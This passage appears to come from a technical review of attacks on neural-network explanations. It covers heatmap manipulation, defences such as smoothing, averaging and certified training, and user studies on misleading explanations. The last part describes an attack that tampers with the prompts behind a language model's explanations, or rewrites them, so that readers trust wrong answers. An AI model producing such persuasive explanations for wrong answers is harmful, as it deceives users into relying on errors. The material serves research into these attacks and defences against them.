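They call this a one-step attack because it alters the picture only once. To choose which picture to blend into it, the attacker still has to query the system once for each candidate, and the system must return explanations for any picture submitted.

Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on pictures from 500 ImageNet classes, using a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-B16). They generated explanations with gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference pictures. The table shows one of their fainter settings, which blends in a fifth of the positively scored values with a weight of 3%. Map change is the sum of absolute changes divided by the original map's total. Confidence change is the average shift in the original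 class's probability, in percentage points.

| Network and explanation | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient map | 56% | 46% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 52% | 46% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 49% | 42% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| ViT-B16, gradient map | 58% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
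| ViT-B16, integrated gradients | 49% | 18% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 89% | 41% | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The attack clearly outperforms random noise of the same strength on the transformer, but only barely on ResNet-18. Doubling the noise strength on ResNet-18 changed all three kinds of map more than the attack did and affected confidence slightly less. When the attack blended in only 1% of the values, ordinary noise changed the integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP maps more at every strength tested. The ResNet-18 results therefore reflect the instability of the maps more than the effect of the attack.

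Stronger settings changed the maps more but also shifted the model's confidence, by an average of up to 16.8 points for DeepLIFT SHAP on ResNet-18. That average doesn't show how many labels flipped. The measure of map change is also imprecise, because raising every score by half would count as a 50% change even though the map would look the same once rescaled for display. This attack only disrupts the explanation, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues could choose what the new explanation would be.

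### Smoothing and averaging the explanation

The curvature account suggests a defence in which the system classifies with the original network but computes the explanation on a copy with softplus units and a $\beta$ of around 1. This takes only one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad has a similar effect by averaging the maps of noisy copies of the picture, but it typically needs 10 to 50 copies and that many times as much computation.

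Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed explanations directly, with 100 attempts per method. For all six methods, the resulting maps resembled their targets less than they had without smoothing, and the perturbations were about as visible or slightly more so. Smoothing therefore makes the attack harder, but this doesn't prove a limit for any particular network, because nobody has calculated $C$.

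In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) object that this defence explains a different network from the one that makes the decision. The difference can be large. For example, a ReLU unit with an input of −0.5 is off and contributes nothing to a gradient map, but in a softplus copy with a $\beta$ of 1, the same unit passes on 38% of the gradient.

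Their alternative leaves the network unchanged and averages the maps from several methods, after scaling each map to the same total. In tests on VGG-16 with 100 pictures, they averaged maps from the gradient method, LRP and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The attacker knew which methods were averaged. Attacking a single method raised the map's correlation with its target by 0.74 to 0.82, while attacking the average raised it by 0.54.

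Averaging therefore gives only partial protection. When the attacker instead tried to remove importance from the centre of the map, the average kept 14% of its original importance there, while single methods kept 1% to 6%. The attack on the average also changed the picture less than any other attack. Rieger and Hansen read this as a further sign of robustness, but the search may have stopped too early, in which case a longer one would do more damage.

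Averaging requires computing one explanation per method, and it doesn't seem to make the maps less accurate. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) covered up the regions that each map marked as most important and measured how quickly the network's output fell. On five ImageNet networks, the average did at least as well as each individual method.

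### Whether the explanation or the model is unstable

Ghorbani and colleagues point out, about their own results, that an explanation that changes easily isn't necessarily wrong. A gradient map correctly shows how sensitive the network is at one exact input, both before and after the attack. The two maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs, so on this view the instability is in the model.

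For gradient maps this is true by definition. In the rippled classifier, the slope in $a$ is zero at one point and 10 at the next. The defence is weaker for guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient while computing it and so doesn't give the network's actual slope.

In Dombrowski and colleagues' attacks, "unstable" describes the network's slopes rather than its outputs, because the class probabilities barely moved. A correct slope can also mislead a reader. Moving $a$ across its whole range changes the rippled classifier's score by at most 0.02, while moving $b$ across its range changes it by 4. A lender who read the second gradient map would conclude that $a$ mattered most, which would be wrong for almost any change an applicant could make.

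So faithfulness depends on what the reader wants to know. If the question is what would happen after a tiny change, smoothing distorts the answer. If it is what drives the decision more generally, smoothing may improve it. Averaging the slope over random shifts in $a$ with a standard deviation of 0.003 would cut its largest value from 10 to about 0.1, which is much closer to the feature's real influence. (That is the value for a very large number of shifts. With 50, the random error would still be about 1.)

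It makes little difference to a threat model whether the weakness is in the interpreter or the network, because the attacker has changed what the reader sees either way. The distinction matters more for choosing a defence. If the network's slopes are the problem, training a network whose slopes change less is the more direct remedy.

### Training for stable explanations

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*. Their method, ATEX, samples points at right angles to the gradient around each training picture and trains the network to give them the same prediction, which tends to keep the gradient from changing direction. They argue that smoothing alone can't be enough, because earlier researchers could still manipulate explanations easily after replacing ReLU with softplus. This argument overlooks the value of $\beta$, since softplus smooths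 an explanation much only when $\beta$ is small. Dombrowski and colleagues used a $\beta$ of around 1 in their defence, but raised it from 10 to 100 in most of their attacks.

Their measurements are better evidence. They attacked networks that classify FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with perturbations of up to 0.08 per pixel. In the attack meant to suppress the most important pixels, ATEX kept 70% of those pixels in the top group, compared with 48% for a network with softplus units alone. On MNIST, the advantage was usually smaller, and ATEX did slightly worse in one test with small perturbations.

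A defence that resists known attacks may still fail against a better one. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) instead calculate limits on the gradient map that hold for every permitted perturbation. They start with the range of values each pixel can take and work out the range of every unit, layer by layer. They then carry these ranges back through the gradient calculation to get a lower and upper limit on the slope for each pixel. Every gradient map the attacker can produce lies within these limits, so the attack is impossible if even the closest map within them is too far from the attacker's target.

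For the linear toy classifier, the ranges shrink to single values, 3 and 4. For the rippled classifier with a budget of 0.01, the slope in $a$ can be anything from −10 to 10, so the range gives no useful guarantee. The ranges for a deep network may be wider than necessary, so a failure to certify doesn't show that an attack exists.

The calculation takes about as long as four forward passes, but the network must be trained for it. Wicker and colleagues add the total width of the ranges to the training loss, which pushes the network towards being linear around each training example. On chest X-rays, an ordinary network resisted the attacks they tried, but they could certify almost nothing about it.

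The accuracy lost to this training varied widely:

| Data | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Income and credit records | None |
| MNIST digits | About 2 points for every 0.01 added to the training range |
| Chest X-rays | 3 points |
| Skin conditions | 5 points |
| Blood cells | 20 points |

In the medical tests, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.025, or about 6 brightness levels, and wanted a map with a small bright square near a corner. A certificate in these tests rules out that kind of map, but doesn't show that the map stays the same. For blood cells, the share of pictures with a certificate rose from 0% to 73%.

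Some evidence suggests that the maps of such networks are also more informative. Wicker and colleagues altered the labels in the income and credit data so that networks would learn to rely on a sensitive feature such as gender. Gradient maps revealed this reliance much more readily in networks trained for certification than in the others. This supports treating the model as the problem, though smoothed explanations might also have revealed the reliance.

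The method doesn't yet work on the networks that the attacks target. The medical images were 28 pixels square, and the largest networks had a little over half a million parameters. The calculation can't handle pooling or batch normalisation, two common types of layer, and on a network the size of VGG-16 the ranges become too wide to prove anything.

Certified training that protects only the label may also partly stabilise the explanation. On the chest X-rays, it reduced the average width of the slope ranges from 10.2 to 0.026, a factor of about 400. Training for stable explanations reduced the width by roughly another factor of 100.

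## Whether explanations lead people to accept wrong predictions

Researchers have mostly scored attacks on explanations by comparing maps, which doesn't show how readers would respond. In the invented example of three attacks, the joint attack did more harm than the label-only attack only if readers accepted its errors at least 19% more often. Some studies have tested people's responses to honest explanations of adversarial pictures, and others have tested their responses to misleading explanations of unaltered inputs.

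### Honest explanations of adversarial pictures

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) attacked a ResNet-101 network on pictures from 20 ImageNet classes, using repeated small gradient steps. This cut its accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. They then asked five crowd workers per picture whether the network's label was relevant, and counted the label as accepted if at least four said yes.

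Workers saw either the whole adversarial picture or only the LIME explanation, which consisted of the eight most important patches. LIME divides a picture into patches, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model to the changes in the network's output.

| What workers saw | Network's error rate | Error rate if accepted labels count as correct | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
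| Whole picture | 92.04% | 76.78% | 22.01% |
| LIME explanation | 92.04% | 70.68% | 30.80% |

The acceptance rates are shares of the errors the attack caused, excluding pictures the network misclassified before the attack. Workers accepted these errors about 40% more often when they saw the explanation.

Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations mitigate the errors, because more people end up agreeing with the network. If the label is wrong, though, the explanation has led people to accept an error. Some of the labels weren't really wrong, because ImageNet gives each photograph one official label even if it shows several things. In one case, the explanation drew attention to a real tripod. In others, it only removed enough context to make "torch" or "honeycomb" seem plausible. Stock and Cisse don't say how many pictures belong to each group. Workers accepted about 58% of the labels on the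 network's ordinary mistakes, so accepting a label that differs from the official one is poor evidence that a person has been fooled.

The explanation also hid the rest of the image, so workers may have accepted more labels just because they could see less. A heatmap shown beside the full image wouldn't have this effect.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, avoided this problem. They showed 320 people without special expertise each whole picture with the network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. About half the participants judged general ImageNet pictures and the rest judged dog breeds. Each participant judged 30 test pictures and saw one kind of explanation throughout, or none. The picture sets contained equal numbers of correct predictions, ordinary errors and adversarial examples, and participants didn't know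 some pictures were adversarial.

The adversarial examples came from PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, twice the usual limit. With weaker settings, the network classified most of the pictures correctly again after the researchers saved them as JPEG files.

The table gives the approximate share of wrong labels that participants accepted on adversarial pictures.

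| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 29% | 32% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 30% | 35% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 25% | 41% |
| Heatmap of the main object | 28% | 33% |
| Three similar training pictures | 25% | 42% |

These are estimates from the published averages for all pictures and for unaltered pictures, assuming a third of the judgements concerned adversarial ones. They match the 75.07% accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues report for similar pictures on adversarial ImageNet examples. Extremal perturbation searches for the regions that best support the predicted class. A separate network produces the heatmap of the main object without using the classifier.

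Seeing similar pictures helped people reject wrong labels for familiar objects. A bird wrongly labelled "lorikeet" looks out of place beside three real lorikeets, with their distinctive blue and orange pattern. For dog breeds, similar pictures raised acceptance of wrong labels by about a third. The network often confused two nearly identical breeds, so the pictures seemed to confirm its mistake. The heatmaps tended to highlight a broad area of the dog's body, which gave people little reason to reject the label.

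An increase of a third is larger than the 19% in the invented example, but it compares an honest explanation with none, rather than a manipulated explanation with an honest one. Explanations also made people more willing to accept labels in general. When the explanation showed similar pictures, people accepted 80% of correct labels on unaltered dog pictures, up from 75%, and 67% of ordinary errors, up from 58%. An attacker who only changes the label may therefore benefit from an explanation without controlling it.

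The result for dog breeds is less certain than it may look in the table, because each combination of picture and explanation had only about two viewers. The significance test that Nguyen and colleagues report for dog breeds also covers all pictures together, not just the adversarial ones. They also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet, who judged 32 of 46 adversarial pictures correctly when the explanation was Grad-CAM and 47 of 64 when it was a set of similar pictures. The difference is too small, and comes from too few people, to favour either kind of explanation.

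The study gives a reason to distrust map-overlap scores as a substitute for testing people. On correctly classified pictures, how well a heatmap covered the labelled object had little relation to whether participants judged the label correctly (the highest correlation was 0.22).

### Anticipating a classifier's mistakes

*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people anticipate a network's errors. Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that people classify easily but networks confidently get wrong. The study's 89 photographs also included some that ResNet-50 had classified correctly and some on which it had made ordinary errors. The 160 participants, in four groups of 40, guessed which of two labels the network had given each photograph. When the network was wrong, the choices were its label and the true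 class.

One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps (heatmaps of the important areas), one saw example pictures, and one saw both. Each set of examples had two pictures from each of the two classes, chosen so that a simplified model of a learner, given these examples, would assign the network's label to the photograph with a probability above 80%.

The published regression implies these rates of correct guesses for a typical participant:

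| Explanation | Natural adversarial errors | Ordinary errors | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Saliency map | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the network would classify images as they did. Saliency maps nearly doubled how often they correctly predicted the network's errors on natural adversarial images, but only to about 50%.

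Both kinds of explanation also made people expect errors where there were none. In a set of pictures containing only natural adversarial errors and correct predictions, saliency maps would improve overall accuracy only if errors made up more than about 10% of the pictures. The threshold for explanations that use examples would be nearly half.

These rates aren't acceptance rates, because people were guessing a hidden label, not deciding whether to accept a visible one. Folke and colleagues suggest that saliency maps may help by showing the network focusing on strange parts of the picture, which warns people that something is wrong. An attack such as ADV2, which keeps the original heatmap, could remove that warning.

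### Hiding a model's use of race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, manipulated the explanation itself. They built a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender and was 83.28% accurate on test cases. They then wrote three explanations of the model as sets of simple rules, each of which matched the model's predictions in 97% to 99% of cases.

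The rules can agree this closely with the model even if they leave out race, because other features can substitute for it. If two features always have the same value, a rule based on one gives the same predictions as a model based on the other. A high agreement score therefore doesn't show that an explanation includes the features the model uses.

Lakkaraju and Bastani randomly assigned 41 law students, all with at least some knowledge of bail decisions, to see either the actual model or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. In an earlier survey, students had most wanted the model to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court.

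| What participants saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The actual model | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted features | 10% |
| Rules with none of these features | 70% |
| Rules with the two wanted features but not race or gender | 88% |

The model was the same in every group, so the differences must come from what participants saw or from chance. Each group had only about ten people, so one answer could move a percentage by about ten points, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to be explained by chance. The reasons participants gave also mostly concerned race and gender.

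All the participants had already answered the survey about which features to exclude, which may have made them more likely to look for race and gender. They were also students, although the study calls them domain experts. In a follow-up, six other students could question the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. Interactive questioning may be a defence, but six people are too few to show that it works.

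The study is good evidence that a misleading explanation can make people approve a model they would otherwise reject. It doesn't show that such an explanation makes them accept a particular wrong prediction. The deception also requires control over how the system generates explanations, which someone who can only alter an input image doesn't have.

### Written explanations of wrong answers

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) defines an adversarial explanation attack as one that changes how an AI system explains a wrong answer, so that people keep trusting it. The attacker leaves the question, the model's answer and the choices on screen unchanged. They might tamper with the instructions that produce the explanation, or intercept and rewrite the text before it reaches the reader.

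This attack doesn't perturb the input, so it has no norm or perturbation budget. It extends the threat model to the explanations users read, but it doesn't test whether small perturbations can fool people.

The study had 205 participants, recruited from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test for language models. The displayed answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, wrote an explanation for every answer. The explanations varied in their reasoning, evidence, tone and format. Smaller language models checked the style and scored how convincing each explanation was, and the researchers removed the weakest.

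In a sample question about how the body keeps food out of the larynx, the displayed answer is "upward movement of the epiglottis". The explanation compares the epiglottis to a smart lid and cites a well-known physiology textbook. The answer is wrong, because the epiglottis folds down over the airway. A reader who half remembers that the epiglottis is involved could easily miss the mistake.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for each rating. The last row of this table is a weighted average of all the ratings.

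| Reason for the rating | Share of wrong-answer ratings | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Prior knowledge | 20% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Trust or distrust in AI | 14% | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| All ratings | 100% | 4.43 | 4.81 |

Fan and colleagues measure the attack's success by the trust miscalibration gap:

$$\Delta T = \bar{T}_{\text{wrong answers}} - \bar{T}_{\text{right answers}}$$

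The paper reports that a positive gap emerges, but the average gap by this definition is negative, at −0.06 among ratings based on the explanation and about −0.37 among all ratings. People trusted the wrong answers slightly less.

The gap was positive for hard questions, at 0.20, but −1.29 for easy ones. It also varied by subject:

| Subject | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
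| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

The positive gap in medicine is worrying because medical systems are an obvious place to use written explanations. But the participants were members of the public answering test questions, not doctors deciding how to treat a patient.

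Fan and colleagues also conclude that people who rely on the explanation can't tell when the answer is wrong, because the difference between 4.53 and 4.59 isn't statistically significant. That doesn't prove the two averages are equal. But the confidence interval runs from 0.05 points in favour of wrong answers to 0.18 in favour of right ones, so a large difference is unlikely within this group of ratings.

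Even this result is hard to interpret, because participants were grouped by the reason they gave after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably have named prior knowledge, so their rating would not be in the explanation group. The ratings in that group would then come disproportionately from people who couldn't tell whether the answer was right, and we would expect them to trust right and wrong answers similarly.

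The design also can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the wrong answer, because every wrong answer came with a misleading explanation and every right answer with a valid one. Without an explanation, people might have rated the wrong answers 3, which would mean the explanations added about 1.5 points of trust, or 4.5, which would mean they added nothing.

The study also did not measure whether people accepted the answers. Participants rated how much they trusted the explanation and never chose an answer themselves, but the paper treats their ratings as willingness to rely on the answer. Someone could accept an answer despite finding its explanation unconvincing, or reject it despite admiring the explanation.

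Comparisons between styles of explanation are better evidence that wording matters. In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations with citations or statistics more than those without outside evidence, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. The ranking of the 126 complete styles is less reliable. The best had a gap of 0.91, but if the ratings were spread evenly, each style would have only about 45 ratings for wrong answers and 15 for right ones. With so few, the best of 126 could reach about 0.9 by chance even if every style had the same true gap of −0.37.

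Some of the claims about who is vulnerable are also weak. Fan and colleagues list people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, but participants who strongly trusted AI had the largest drop in ratings for wrong answers, from 5.78 to 4.61. That group contained only about five people. The study also found that trust fell as people detected more attacks in a row, but it counted any wrong answer rated 1 to 3 as a detection. Someone who rates everything low would be counted as detecting many attacks in a row and then giving another low rating, even if they noticed none of the attacks.

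### The missing experiment

No participants in these studies judged a perturbed input with a manipulated explanation. Nguyen and colleagues perturbed the pictures but did not manipulate the explanations, while Lakkaraju and Bastani, and separately Fan and colleagues, manipulated the explanations but not the inputs. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had attacked heatmaps without studying the effect on the people who use them. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have filled this gap.

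A direct test would give different groups of people the same pictures with the same wrong labels. One group would see no heatmap, another would see the heatmap produced by an ordinary label-only attack, and a third would see a heatmap that the attacker chose to support the wrong label. Every group would have to see the same confidence, since confidence alone could influence people. The test should also include correctly labelled pictures, to check whether explanations make people accept errors in particular or just agree more often. The pictures should be hard to judge without help, as dog breeds were for most participants.

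Such a study would need to be fairly large. Suppose people accept 42% of wrong labels with the ordinary heatmap and 50% with the chosen heatmap, a relative increase of 19%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 600 independent judgements per group, and more if each person judges many pictures. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, each group judging dog breeds made only about 300 to 350 judgements on adversarial pictures.
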